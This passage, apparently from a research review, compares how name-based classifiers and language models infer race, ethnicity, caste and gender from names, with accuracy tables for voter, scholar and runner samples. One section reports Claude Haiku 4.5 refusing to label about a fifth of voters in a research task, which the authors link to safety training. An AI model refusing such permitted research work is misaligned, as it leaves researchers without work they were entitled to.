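The surname at birth is a better input, but few lists include it. Many Southern women keep their maiden name as a middle name, so Dasanaike treated a middle name that looks like a surname as a maiden name. In North Carolina, 42% of women who shared their partner's surname had such a middle name, compared with 12% of the men in those couples, who served as a check on the rule. In Florida, the figure for women was only 15%. The rule recovered just 20% of the earlier surnames on record in North Carolina, and accuracy rose to 25.6% for Hispanic women with a partner of another race and to 29.9% for Asian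 women.

A classifier can ignore the surname of every woman who shares one with her partner, which does not require knowing her maiden name. This improves accuracy for women whose partner is of another race but lowers it for the majority, whose partner is of the same race. Dasanaike also tried giving the surname less weight by treating it as evidence about the partner's race, but this improved individual labels only marginally.

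Local marriage rules affect which inputs mislead a classifier. In Lebanon, a woman usually keeps her family surname when she marries, but the state moves her registration to her husband's place of origin, so her registered locality can be misleading. A classifier that predicted religious sect from name and locality was right for about 88.6% of women registered on their own sect's list but only 29.4% of women registered on another sect's list. Using the name alone raised accuracy for the second group to 52.0%.

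### Neighbourhoods and income

When a surname is a weak clue, the classification can depend mostly on the address, and the errors then vary with income. The surname Johnson is about three times as common among Black people as among White people (34.63 ÷ 58.97 × 5.2), so BISG will label every Johnson White in a neighbourhood with more than about three White residents for every Black one. Counting only these two groups, a Johnson has a 15% probability of being Black in a neighbourhood that is 85% White and 5% Black, and an 86% probability in one that is 30% White and 60% Black.

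The surname Garcia, by contrast, is about 44 times as common among Hispanic people as among everyone else. Its bearers are 91% Hispanic, in a population that is 18.7% Hispanic. BISG would label someone named Garcia as Hispanic in almost any neighbourhood that is more than about 2% Hispanic.

Black people with common surnames are hardest to identify in wealthy neighbourhoods, because most residents there are White. In the voter files of Florida and North Carolina, *Misclassification and bias in predictions of individual ethnicity from administrative records* found that BISG mislabelled about half of Black voters in census tracts with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000 and nearly all of them in the wealthiest tracts. The error rate also rose with income for Hispanic voters, but much less steeply, and stayed near 50% for Asian voters at every income level. For White voters it was highest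 in the poorest tracts, where more of their neighbours belong to other groups.

Dasanaike and Imai argue that much of this gradient comes from the generic base rate that BISG uses for unlisted surnames. Among voters with such surnames, replacing that rate with an embedding-based prediction flattened the gradient considerably. But unlisted surnames can't be the main explanation for Black voters, because only about 8% of those in their data have one, while the error rate for all Black voters in the richest tracts is near 100%. Surnames such as Johnson and Brown are listed, and the table's figures for them are accurate. Applying the full-name embedding to people with listed surnames also improved predictions in most income bands, though by less.

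Argyle and Barber instead trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the BISG probabilities, each voter's party, sex, age and donation history, and neighbourhood characteristics such as income. The training data came from Florida voters whose race was on record, with extra weight given to small groups. In North Carolina, whose voters were not in the training data, the model reduced the share of Black voters missed from 34.1% to 27.1%. In tracts with a median income of $80,000 to $100,000, it cut the error rate for Black voters by almost half.

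The model missed slightly more White voters, 8.3% instead of 6.9%, and hardly changed the results for Asian and Hispanic voters. It also needs training records with self-reported race, and users have to assume that income, politics and race are related in the same way in the place the training records come from and the place they are studying. That assumption is awkward for anyone who wants to use the labels to study income or politics.

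Better inputs therefore reduce the income pattern but don't remove it. If distinctive first names are more common among poorer Black families, first names may be least useful for richer Black families, where they are most needed. A longer surname table would have almost no effect on the pattern.

### Categories that join unlike names

The category "Asian" on US forms covers people whose names have no common origin. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) sorts surnames by origin, with separate groups for East Asian, South Asian, and Southeast Asian and Pacific surnames. (It puts Black families and white families long settled in the United States in a single group, for the reasons above.) Barnes and colleagues likewise split the census category into East, South and Southeast Asian names before labelling computer scientists.

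Merging such groups after classifying is harmless, because a tool that mistakes a Korean name for a Chinese one still labels it "Asian" correctly. Errors arise when a method merges the groups first and then combines several clues. Suppose the Asian category consists of k equally large subgroups. A share a of one subgroup has a certain first name, a share b of the same subgroup has a certain surname, and nobody in the other subgroups has either. If the two names are independent within the subgroup, the share of Asian people with both is ab ÷ k. BIFSG multiplies the first name's share of all Asian people, a ÷ k, by the surname's share, b ÷ k, and gets ab ÷ k². It therefore underestimates how common the full name is among Asian people by a factor of k.

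Dasanaike and Imai think this is part of why their full-name embedding does well on Asian voters. Tables for each subgroup would also help, but the census name files have only one Asian column.

Many Filipino families have had Spanish surnames since colonial times, so a classifier can easily mislabel them as Hispanic. In Pipal and colleagues' sample, pyethnicity labelled 6.5% of Asian voters Hispanic, about three times the rate for White voters. First names help only if they aren't also Spanish or English.

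These schemes differ in where they put Middle Eastern names. The US Census counts people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as White. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* puts Southwest Asian surnames with Indian ones, while NamePrism has a broad group called "Muslim". Language models often answer "Middle Eastern" even when that isn't an option, and Pipal and colleagues count such answers as no label. Answers outside their four categories, most of them "Middle Eastern", made up 1 to 3% of all answers for North Carolina voters and 8 to 13% for political science authors, who come from many countries.

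Pipal and colleagues also tried the census convention, counting voters labelled Middle Eastern as White. For Qwen, a small model that runs on a laptop, this raised the share of voters with a label by 1.9 points, from 95.6% to 97.5%. The share labelled correctly rose by only about 0.3 points, from 70.3% to 70.6%. This implies that roughly one in six of the voters Qwen called Middle Eastern had reported being White, compared with 28% of the whole sample. The figures are rounded, but they suggest that these names are poor evidence that someone is White in the census sense.

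Some names are hard to classify because several groups share them. Comenetz of the Census Bureau notes that Ali is common in South Asia, East Africa and the Middle East, so people called Ali could be Asian, Black or White on a US form. The Journal lists Mohamed among the surnames most typical of Black Americans in the 2020 Census. An address or a country of birth could separate some of these people, but adding more names to the data would not.

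Some categories don't correspond to any naming tradition. Argyle and Barber found that BISG missed 99.7% of Florida voters who reported an "other" race, and their random forest missed 94.9%. In Pipal and colleagues' sample, about 70% of the labels that surname-only tools gave American Indian, multiracial and "Other" voters were White. The surnames most typical of American Indians include Hunt and Jacobs, which are also ordinary English surnames. For these groups, the solution is to ask people their race or ethnicity.

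People also disagree about the boundaries between groups. A second coder checked 75 of the political science authors and agreed with the first on 86.7% of those whose race could be judged. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the first coder on 89.5% of the authors it labelled. When Pipal and colleagues stopped counting disagreements between Asian and White, or Hispanic and White, as errors, Haiku's agreement rose to 97.4%. Most of its disagreements with the first coder were therefore about people whom two human coders might also have classified differently.

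## Measured accuracy, group by group

Accuracy figures from different studies are hard to compare because each study has its own mix of people and its own rule for names that a tool can't label. Pipal and colleagues avoided both problems by running many tools on the same North Carolina voters.

### Ten classifiers on the same voters

The sample comes from the state's March 2026 voter file, which has 9.1 million records. The scores below exclude the 2,000 sampled voters who chose a category that none of the tools can return. The remaining 17,998 voters include 2,998 in the Asian group and 5,000 in each of the other groups.

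The researchers ran WRU, the BISG program, in three versions: with the surname alone, with the surname and county, and with the surname and census tract. Predictrace looks up the surname in a census table, while ethnicolr, rethnicity and pyethnicity use the letters of the full name. The three language models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each received the full name, a country code and a list of possible answers that included "Unknown".

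The table's four group columns give recall, and a voter without a label counts as a miss. The last column covers only the Black voters the tool labelled.

| Classifier | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Share of Black voters labelled | Correct among labelled Black voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRU, surname only | 95.7% | 16.6% | 79.2% | 61.4% | 99.9% | 16.7% |
| WRU, with county | 85.3% | 54.3% | 78.2% | 59.4% | 99.2% | 54.7% |
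| WRU, with census tract | 88.0% | 62.5% | 78.1% | 62.1% | 99.6% | 62.8% |
| predictrace | 90.1% | 15.2% | 53.8% | 59.4% | 94.8% | 16.1% |
| ethnicolr | 95.1% | 37.0% | 81.3% | 51.4% | 100% | 37.0% |
| rethnicity | 66.3% | 71.5% | 79.2% | 80.5% | 100% | 71.5% |
| pyethnicity | 87.7% | 64.1% | 84.8% | 76.5% | 100% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.4% | 44.4% | 85.1% | 75.8% | 82.6% | 53.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.5% | 49.3% | 82.1% | 71.7% | 93.8% | 52.6% |
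| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.5% | 16.8% | 77.2% | 62.8% | 25.0% | 67.2% |

Black voters have the lowest recall in eight of the ten rows. The exceptions are rethnicity, which does worst on White voters, and WRU with census tracts, where Black and Asian voters have nearly equal recall.

The choice of tool matters far more for Black voters than for Hispanic voters. Black recall ranges from 15% to 72%, while Hispanic recall stays between 77% and 85% in every row except predictrace. Predictrace leaves 30% of Hispanic voters unlabeled because it returns nothing for surnames missing from its table. Dasanaike and Imai's breakdown implies that the same share of Hispanic voters have unlisted surnames.

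Adding the census tract of a voter's address to the surname raises recall by 46 percentage points for Black voters and lowers it by 8 for White voters, while Hispanic and Asian recall barely change. In this sample, the classifier correctly labels about 2,300 more Black voters and about 400 fewer White voters with the tract than without it.

High recall can come with many false labels. Rethnicity finds the most Black voters, but its precision is only 66.1%, meaning that 66.1% of the people it labels Black report being Black. Pyethnicity finds fewer (64.1%), but its precision is 81.0%. It also has the highest overall accuracy of the ten classifiers, at 78.5%. Both precision figures would be lower on a list with a smaller share of Black people.

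### Names that language models leave unlabelled

Claude Haiku 4.5 has the highest accuracy in the study on the voters it labels (89.3%) but the lowest across all voters (45.1%). The overall figure is low because it labels only 50.5% of voters. It labels 25.0% of Black voters and gets 67.2% of those right, so it correctly classifies 16.8% of the group, about the same as WRU with surnames alone.

The 89.3% partly reflects which groups Haiku labels. It labels 82% of Hispanic voters and 71% of Asian voters, but only 33% of White voters. Although Hispanic and Asian voters are 44% of the sample, they make up about 68% of the people it labels, and it scores best or nearly best on these groups.

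Within each group, it also labels the easier names. Pyethnicity labels everyone, so its accuracy can serve as a measure of how hard the names are:

| Voters | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled by Haiku | 91.8% | 76.5% | 94.1% | 88.9% |
| Not labelled by Haiku | 85.7% | 59.9% | 43.1% | 46.6% |

The first row also allows a comparison on the same people. Of the Black voters whom Haiku labels, pyethnicity labels 76.5% correctly and Haiku 67.2%. Across all voters whom both label, their accuracy is nearly equal, at 90.0% for pyethnicity and 89.3% for Haiku.

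Pipal and colleagues also let the conventional tools skip difficult names. For each language model, they kept only the voters about whom pyethnicity or WRU was most confident, in the same number as the model had labelled:

| Language model | Share of voters labelled | Accuracy | pyethnicity at equal coverage | WRU with census tract at equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | 89.3% | 94.1% | 88.4% |
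| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.7% | 78.6% | 81.8% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | 73.5% | 80.1% | 75.9% |

Pyethnicity performs best in all three comparisons. However, the half of voters it classifies most confidently includes only 29.4% of Black voters, so equal overall coverage doesn't mean fair coverage of each group.

A label can be missing for several reasons. For 20.9% of the voters (counting the 2,000 in other categories), Haiku returned an explicit refusal, which was either an empty answer or a statement that it would not classify people by race. It returned "Unknown" for another 29.0% and a category outside the four for 1.1%. Gemini almost never returned an explicit refusal. Haiku returned none when asked to guess gender, which suggests that its refusals come from safety training about race. The unlabelled Black voters also differ in age from the rest, which matters for any study that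 uses the labels.

Haiku's coverage varies widely with small changes to the request. In a test on 2,000 voters, it labelled 53.8% when given the full name, 28.8% when given only the surname and 9.9% when given only the first name. Adding the voter's county to the full name cut coverage to 31.1%, although the county is useful evidence. Pipal and colleagues suggest that requests draw more refusals when they look more like queries about an identifiable person.

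They also tried different wordings on 200 voters. Asking for the person's "ethnic or cultural background" produced a label for 1% of them. Saying that the labels were for aggregate research raised coverage from 50% to 82%, but accuracy among the labelled voters fell from 80% to 61%. The number of labels rose from 100 to 164, and the number of correct ones from 80 to about 100. If the first 100 voters kept their labels, about 31% of the extra 64 labels were right, slightly better than the 25% expected from picking one of four groups at random.

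Since the missing labels fall on hard names, filling them in from another tool gains nothing. Using pyethnicity wherever Haiku gave no label produced an accuracy of 78.1%, against 78.5% for pyethnicity alone. Treating the model's answer as one more clue in Bayes' rule works better:

P(r | s, g, L) ∝ P(r | s, g) × P(L | r)

L is the model's answer or, if it gives none, the kind of non-answer, and P(L | r) is how often members of group r get that result. Haiku leaves out Black voters about four times as often as Hispanic ones, so a missing label multiplies the odds that a voter is Black rather than Hispanic by about four.

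With this formula, accuracy rose from 74.1% for BISG with census tracts to 78.3% with Haiku's answers and 79.4% with Gemini's. The formula counts the surname twice, because both BISG and the language model use it, which makes the probabilities too extreme. A regression that avoids the double counting reached 81.4% with Gemini's answers, though part of that gain came from fitting the probabilities to this sample. Both methods need people whose race is known, to estimate how often each answer occurs.

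### Language models against BISG

*Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, which Noah Dasanaike published in January 2026, reports more favourable results for language models. Dasanaike tested Gemini and five other language models on the same Florida and North Carolina voters, 2,500 from each group in each state. The models received each voter's full name and county and were told to choose one group from a list. BISG received the surname and county. Every figure in the table is recall, with Florida first and North Carolina second.

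| Classifier | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.4% / 84.4% | 81.7% / 80.0% | 92.3% / 84.9% | 72.8% / 84.5% |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% / 88.2% | 72.2% / 68.3% | 91.6% / 85.7% | 61.6% / 79.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.6% / 90.5% | 48.9% / 52.1% | 91.4% / 83.8% | 51.2% / 70.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 88.7% / 89.6% | 61.4% / 59.3% | 92.6% / 85.6% | 62.4% / 79.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 90.9% / 86.4% | 59.3% / 66.4% | 90.3% / 81.6% | 57.3% / 77.4% |
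| GLM-4.7-Flash | 70.1% / 83.5% | 43.1% / 60.6% | 94.9% / 78.4% | 40.5% / 67.4% |
| BISG | 86.8% / 85.0% | 48.8% / 53.1% | 88.8% / 77.0% | 48.5% / 60.5% |

Only some language models beat BISG. Gemini has a large lead over it for Black voters, but GPT-4.1-mini has none, and GLM-4.7-Flash does worse than BISG for three of the four groups in Florida.

The BISG row is also a weak baseline because it uses counties. In Pipal and colleagues' sample, replacing the county with the census tract raised Black recall from 54.3% to 62.5%, which would close part of the gap.

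The two studies' results for Gemini seem to conflict. In North Carolina, Gemini 3 Flash labelled 80.0% of Black voters correctly in Dasanaike's test, but Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled only 44.4% correctly in Pipal and colleagues' test. Differences between the voter samples are very unlikely to explain the gap, because BISG with counties scored almost the same in both: 85.0% and 85.3% for White voters, 53.1% and 54.3% for Black voters, 77.0% and 78.2% for Hispanic voters, and 60.5% and 59.4% for Asian voters.

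Missing labels explain only part of the gap. If Gemini 2.5 Flash had correctly labelled every Black voter it left out, its recall would still have been about 62%. The rest must come from the model or the instruction. Gemini 3 Flash is a generation newer, and Pipal and colleagues' instruction described the voters as academic authors, which may have made Black labels less likely. Nobody has run both models with both instructions, so the size of each effect is unknown.

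Dasanaike also tested the models with parts of the input removed. In Florida, Gemini's overall accuracy was 83.8% with the full name and county, 82.8% with the full name alone, 76.0% with the surname and county, and 69.7% with the surname alone. Adding the county raised its accuracy by about 6 points when it had only the surname and by 1 point when it had the full name. GLM-4.7-Flash was less accurate with the county (62.3%) than without it (70.7%).

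Gemini relies less than BISG on where people live, and this also shows in how their errors vary with local income. Among North Carolina's Black voters, BISG's error rate rose by 3.7 points for every $10,000 increase in an area's median income. The trend in Gemini's errors narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Other changes had effects too small for the tests to measure. Adding party registration raised Gemini's accuracy from 84.7% to 86.7% in a sample of 300, a difference of six people. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy by 1.0 point in Florida and lowered it by 0.3 in North Carolina. The larger and more expensive Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse than Gemini 3 Flash in both states. Accuracy ranged from 75.7% to 81.3% across six versions of the instruction, so the wording matters at least as much as any of these changes.

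No model in either study is newer than January 2026, and later ones may do better. Gemini 3 Flash's lead over older models suggests that the older models missed some of the information in full names. But names alone can't give perfect accuracy, because some Black and White Americans have identical names.

### Whether the models had already seen the answers

North Carolina puts its voter file online, so a language model's training data could have included these voters' names alongside their race. Its score would then partly reflect memorization, and the model would be less accurate on a private list of customers or patients.

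Florida, unlike North Carolina, releases its voter file only on formal request, so comparing Dasanaike's two states is a rough test of whether the models memorised voter records. Five of the six models scored higher overall in North Carolina. But the gains came mainly from Asian voters, whose recall rose by 12 to 27 points, while Hispanic recall fell for every model. BISG showed the same pattern, with Asian recall up 12 points and Hispanic recall down 12, even though it uses census tables and can't have memorised anyone. The most likely explanation is that Asian names are easier to recognise in North Carolina and Hispanic names are harder.

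Pipal and colleagues compared voters who registered before and after each model's training data ended. Haiku correctly labeled 82.6% of the earlier voters and 81.5% of the 675 later ones. Given the sample size, a drop of more than about 5 points is unlikely. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen were slightly more accurate on the later voters.

These tests make large-scale memorisation of voter records unlikely, but they don't rule out that the models rely on published name tables. Chasalow and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Flash write 1,000 typical surnames for each group, and between 97% and 100% of those surnames appear in the 2020 Census table. The model's training data ended in January 2025, more than a year before that table came out, but the 2000 and 2010 tables had been public for years.

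The lists also show the familiar difference in precision between groups. The Hispanic surname list covers 50% of Florida's Hispanic voters, and 81% of the voters with a listed surname are Hispanic. The Black surname list covers 53% of Black voters, but only 25% of the people with a listed surname are Black. Even a Black surname list that the researchers built from census figures, choosing common and distinctive surnames, had a precision of only 46% and covered 33% of Black voters.

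Memorization is a greater concern with public figures. Dasanaike asked the models to sort 130 Indian members of parliament into Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, two official categories of historically disadvantaged communities. All 130 held seats reserved for one of these categories, so their membership is a legal fact. Gemini 3 Flash classified 129 correctly, compared with the 83 that would be correct if everyone were labelled Scheduled Caste. But the model's training data could have included which seat each member holds.

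Accuracy was much lower for ordinary names, though the task was also harder, with four caste categories instead of two. Gemini correctly classified 74.0% of 300 landowners in Bihar and 57.0% of 300 elected village heads in Rajasthan. Accuracy for Scheduled Caste names differed more, at 97.3% in Bihar and 48.0% in Rajasthan. Dasanaike attributes this to Bihar surnames such as Paswan and Dusadh that indicate caste, while names in the Rajasthan data lack consistent markers. A classifier that does well on a group in one Indian state may therefore do poorly on the same group in another.

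A test on 1,000 American local officials raises a similar doubt. Gemini was 90.4% accurate with the name and city but 81.4% with the name alone. BISG scored 84.5% in the earlier study that supplied the data. Adding the city raised Gemini's accuracy by 9 points, compared with 1 point for adding the county among Florida voters. The city may be a better clue than the county, but a name and city together can also identify a particular official.

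The Lebanese voter file isn't online, so memory is a less likely explanation for the results there. Dasanaike sampled 500 voters from each of seven religious sects. These are Gemini 3 Flash's recall figures:

| Sect | Recall |
|---|---|
| Armenian Orthodox | 97.4% |
| Shia | 86.4% |
| Maronite | 77.0% |
| Sunni | 76.8% |
| Druze | 55.2% |
| Roman Orthodox | 45.2% |
| Roman Catholic | 12.2% |

Picking a sect at random would be right 14.3% of the time, so the model's accuracy for Roman Catholics is no better than chance. Dasanaike suggests that they and the Roman Orthodox share names with other Christian sects. The sample has equal numbers from every sect, so sample size can't explain the spread in accuracy. The overall accuracy of 64.3% is a poor guide to the model's accuracy on any one sect.

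### Scholars from many countries

Voters in two American states have mostly American names, but *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* tested the tools on journal authors, many of whom live outside the United States. Lockhart, King and Munsch emailed 139,882 of them, received responses from 14%, and then ran the tools on the names as they appear in Web of Science, a database of publications.

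The scoring favoured the tools. People could choose several races, and a label counted as correct if it matched any of them. For predictrace, the researchers accepted a match from either the first name or the surname. They also excluded anyone for whom a tool returned no answer, so their figures aren't strictly recall.

Overall accuracy for race and ethnicity ranged from 47% to 86% across the four tools. Predictrace did best, with an error rate of 14%. Its error rate was below 10% for White, Chinese, Vietnamese and Korean scholars, but between 55% and 80% for Black scholars, Filipino scholars, scholars from the Middle East and North Africa, and people who described themselves as "Other". The Filipino figure is based on only 73 people.

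Pipal and colleagues also tested Predictrace, which was right about 73.4% of the Asian voters it labelled, compared with more than 90% of the Asian scholars in the survey. The survey's lenient scoring probably explains some of that difference. Another reason may be that a larger share of the scholars were born in Asia, so their surnames are less likely to have come from a non-Asian spouse or ancestor. The two results are much closer for Black people. Predictrace mislabelled most of the Black scholars, even under the lenient rules, and 84% of the Black voters it labelled.

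Men and women had nearly the same error rates for race, but the causes seem to differ. Among the people predictrace misclassified, 15% of women had published under another surname, compared with 7% of men.

Pipal and colleagues also ran the tools on their 300 political science authors. Two of the three tools trained on American voter files were less accurate on the authors than on the voters. Accuracy fell from 73.7% to 55.8% for rethnicity and from 78.5% to 71.0% for pyethnicity. The third, ethnicolr, rose from 67.9% to 74.6%. Of the authors each tool labelled, Haiku got 89.5% right, Gemini 2.5 Flash 88.7% and surname-only WRU 80.3%. If unlabelled authors count as errors, Gemini comes first with about 80%, followed by ethnicolr, while Haiku drops to about 61% and WRU to about 54%.

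That sample deliberately included many authors who were hard to classify, such as those on whom WRU and an earlier language model had disagreed. When the researchers weighted the results to match all cited authors, Haiku's accuracy among the authors it labelled was 94.3% and WRU's was 94.6%. The language models' advantage was mostly on the hard cases. The test also measures agreement with perceived race, not self-reported race.

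### Gender tools and Chinese names

Gender tools mostly work from a table of how often men and women have each first name. They are far more accurate overall than race tools, but they can still make very large errors for particular groups. In Lockhart and colleagues' survey, the most popular tool, Genderize.io, had an error rate of 4.6%. It was wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men, which works out to roughly 7% and 2%. The error rate was 43% for Chinese women and 13% for Chinese men.

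(Pipal and colleagues cite the survey for a range of 43% to 76% for Chinese women, but the 76% is a different figure, the proportion of misgendered Chinese scholars who are women.)

The tool mislabelled every non-binary scholar it classified, because its only labels are male and female. It also misgendered 57% of transgender scholars, and 92% of those it misgendered were also non-binary.

A test with many more Chinese participants gives consistent results. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) tested three tools on 11,999 marathon finishers from 137 countries, half of them women. Race organisers had recorded the runners' gender. An error here is a wrong answer or no answer.

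| Tool | All runners | Europe | Asia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NamSor | 4.8% | 0.4% | 12.8% | 23.3% |
| Genderize.io | 8.0% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 26.0% |
| Gender API | 8.7% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 27.8% |

Chinese runners made up 17% of the sample but accounted for about 83% of NamSor's errors. Genderize.io's 26.0% for China is close to the 28% that the scholars' survey would predict for a group with equal numbers of men and women. Two of the tools were less accurate for women than for men. Gender API labelled 12.1% of women as men and 4.7% of men as women, whereas NamSor's errors were split almost evenly between the two.

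Accepting only answers that met a 90% confidence threshold reduced NamSor's errors from 4.8% to 1.1% of the names it labelled, but it raised the share of runners with a wrong or missing answer from 4.8% to 21.7%.

The cause is mostly the spelling. Chinese characters have meanings that often indicate whether a name is a man's or a woman's, but English-language databases replace the characters with Pinyin, the standard romanisation, which records only the sound. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of two names, one masculine and one feminine, that both become Zhang Wei. The two names differ in tone as well as in writing, but databases usually drop the accents that mark tone. *For the Misgendered Chinese in Gender Bias Research* (2024) makes the same point with the syllable "yan", which can stand for many characters, some typical of women's names and others of men's.

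Pipal and colleagues measured how much information about gender is left in romanised Chinese given names. They picked 10,000 of these names from a dataset that records the gender of about 30 million shareholders of Chinese companies. Half the names are used mainly by women, and they deliberately included many ambiguous ones. As with shared surnames, a tool can do no better than guess the majority, in this case the majority gender for each name. Averaged over the 10,000 names, that guess is right for 79.7% of people.

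In the next table, a label counts as correct if it matches the gender of most people with that name, so a perfect tool could score 100%.

| Tool | Names labelled | Correct among labelled names | Correct among all names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genderize.io | 79.3% | 70.4% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4% | 87.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2% | 85.1% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6% | 81.7% | 6.2% |
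| gender (an R package) | 3.8% | 56.5% | 2.1% |

The language models again label mainly the easy names. Haiku and Genderize.io were equally accurate, at 85.4%, on the 735 names that both labelled. Gemini was more accurate than Genderize.io on the 2,308 names that both labelled, at 87.7% against 80.9%. However, Gemini's low coverage makes it a poor way to find women. It labelled 40.8% of the mostly female names as female, compared with 61.6% for Genderize.io and 10.4% for Haiku.

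Prompting a model to give an answer doesn't supply the information it lacks. When the researchers asked Haiku which gender a name is more commonly associated with, it labelled all 200 test names instead of 8% of them, and its accuracy on the names it labelled fell from 94% to 55%.

Common names are easier to classify, so a tool scores higher when each name is weighted by its number of bearers than when each name counts once. Weighting raises Genderize.io's score among labelled names from 70.4% to 84.2%. This probably partly explains why NamSor did better on the Chinese marathon runners than in an earlier test. Sebo (2022), in *How accurate are gender detection tools*, drew 20,000 Pinyin given names from a list on which each counted once, and NamSor gave a wrong answer or none for 53% of them. It failed for 23.3% of the runners, though the tool may also have improved between the two tests.

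A mostly Western sample can hide differences in accuracy between groups. For the international authors in *Inferring gender from first names*, Genderize got 96.6% right and Gender API 96.1%. In Pipal and colleagues' sample of political scientists, every gender tool was right for at least 97% of the authors it labelled.

Human readers seem to face the same obstacle. In *The Legibility Gap*, Wang, Cervantez and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,500 people from China, South Korea, Italy and Germany to choose scholars for an advertising campaign. Some participants learned what share of their first choices were women, and then everyone chose one more scholar. This feedback raised the share who picked a Western woman from 7.8% to 21.4%. Among Chinese and Korean participants, it raised the share who picked a woman from China or South Korea only from 8.1% to 9.0%, which could be due to chance. Familiarity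 with Chinese or Korean names didn't help, presumably because participants saw them in English spelling. Software that reads Chinese characters can recover the gender cue, but English-language publications and databases rarely include the characters.

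## Why the same classifier scores differently on different populations

Overall accuracy is an average of the groups' recalls, with each group weighted by its base rate:

accuracy = Σ P(r) × recall(r)

A classifier's accuracy can depend on P(r), group r's share of the people tested. A program that labels everyone White scores 74% on a contact list that is 74% White. The same program scores 28% on Pipal and colleagues' North Carolina sample, where 28% of the scored voters are White.

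Two studies of North Carolina voters show the effect with a real classifier, the WRU program. Pipal and colleagues gave it each voter's surname and census tract, and used a deliberately balanced sample. Xin and colleagues gave it the first name, surname and ZIP code area, and used 1.85 million voters from 100 ZIP codes without balancing the sample. The table leaves out people who reported some other race.

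| Group | Share of voters, Pipal | Recall, Pipal | Share of voters, Xin | Recall, Xin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 27.8% | 88.0% | 68.9% | 91.0% |
| Black | 27.8% | 62.5% | 24.1% | 64.7% |
| Hispanic | 27.8% | 78.1% | 5.2% | 79.5% |
| Asian | 16.7% | 62.1% | 1.8% | 56.9% |
| Overall accuracy | | 73.8% | | 83.4% |

The recalls are close, but the overall scores are almost ten points apart. Applying Xin's recalls to Pipal's mix of voters gives an accuracy of 74.8%. The mix therefore accounts for about 8.6 points of the gap, and the differences between the two versions of the classifier account for about one.

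### How the ranking of tools changes

Pipal and colleagues recalculated every tool's accuracy as if their voters had the make-up of the US population, weighting the groups at 61% White, 13% Black, 20% Hispanic and 6% Asian. The accuracy figures cover only the voters each tool labelled.

| Classifier | Accuracy in the sample | Accuracy with US weights | Rank in the sample | Rank with US weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
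| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.3% | 90.2% | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6% | 84.7% | 2 | 2 |
| pyethnicity | 78.5% | 83.4% | 3 | 3 |
| WRU, with census tract | 74.1% | 81.3% | 4 | 5 |
| rethnicity | 73.7% | 70.4% | 5 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.5% | 77.7% | 6 | 9 |
| WRU, with county | 70.7% | 78.5% | 7 | 8 |
| ethnicolr | 67.9% | 82.2% | 8 | 4 |
| WRU, surname only | 63.5% | 80.1% | 9 (tied) | 7 |
| predictrace | 63.5% | 80.5% | 9 (tied) | 6 |

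Rethnicity drops from fifth place to last because it correctly classifies only 66.3% of White voters. Surname-only WRU correctly classifies 95.7% of White voters and 16.7% of Black voters, so its accuracy rises by more than 16 points when the White share increases. With the other three groups in their US proportions, the two tools are equally accurate when about 42% of the population is White, and WRU is more accurate above that share. Once the White share passes about 70%, rethnicity is less accurate than labelling everyone White.

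With the US weights, one percentage point of White recall affects overall accuracy as much as 4.7 points of Black recall (61 ÷ 13). Overall accuracy can therefore fall even when recall for Black voters improves greatly. Adding the county to the surname raises WRU's recall for Black voters from 16.7% to 54.7% and lowers its recall for White voters from 95.7% to 85.5%. This raises overall accuracy by 7.2 points in the sample but lowers it by 1.6 points with US weights.

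Haiku ranks first, but it labels only half of the voters. Its 90.2% is the average of its accuracy within each group, weighted by the US population mix as if it labelled the same share of every group. In fact it labels White voters far less often than Hispanic voters, so in a population with the US mix it would label only about 44% of people and get about 92% of those right. If missing labels count as errors, its accuracy would fall from 45.1% in the sample to 40.0% in that population, while Gemini's would rise from 71.2% to 77.0%.

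A classifier that barely works can also score well on a mostly White population. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning set to high, labelled 91% of a balanced sample of voters as White and classified only 33% of the sample correctly, compared with 73% with reasoning off. If it recognised every White voter, its recall for the other three groups must have averaged about 11%. With the same recall, it would score about 77% on a list that was 74% White.

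### How much the mix explains

When a classifier does better on one dataset than another, the difference in ethnic mix may account for only part of the gap. On the American local officials, for example, Gemini 3 Flash scored about 6 points higher than on the balanced voter samples, and BISG about 16 points higher. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike attributes the higher scores to the officials being about 65% White, since White names are generally easier to classify.

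As a rough check, the recalls from the voter samples can be applied to a population that is 65% White, with the rest divided equally among the other three groups. BISG's accuracy then rises to about 78%, so the ethnic mix explains roughly 10 of its 16 extra points. Gemini's accuracy rises only to 86% with its Florida recalls and 84% with its North Carolina ones. Even if all the non-White people were Hispanic, the group Gemini recognises best in Florida, its accuracy would reach only 89.8%. Something else must have made the officials easier for Gemini to classify, and one possibility is that some of them were named in its training data.

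Gemini's accuracy changes less across populations than BISG's because its recall varies less between groups. In North Carolina, Gemini's recall ranges from 80.0% to 84.9%, while BISG's ranges from 53.1% to 85.0%. A classifier with the same recall for every group would have the same accuracy on any mix of those groups.

### Precision in North Carolina

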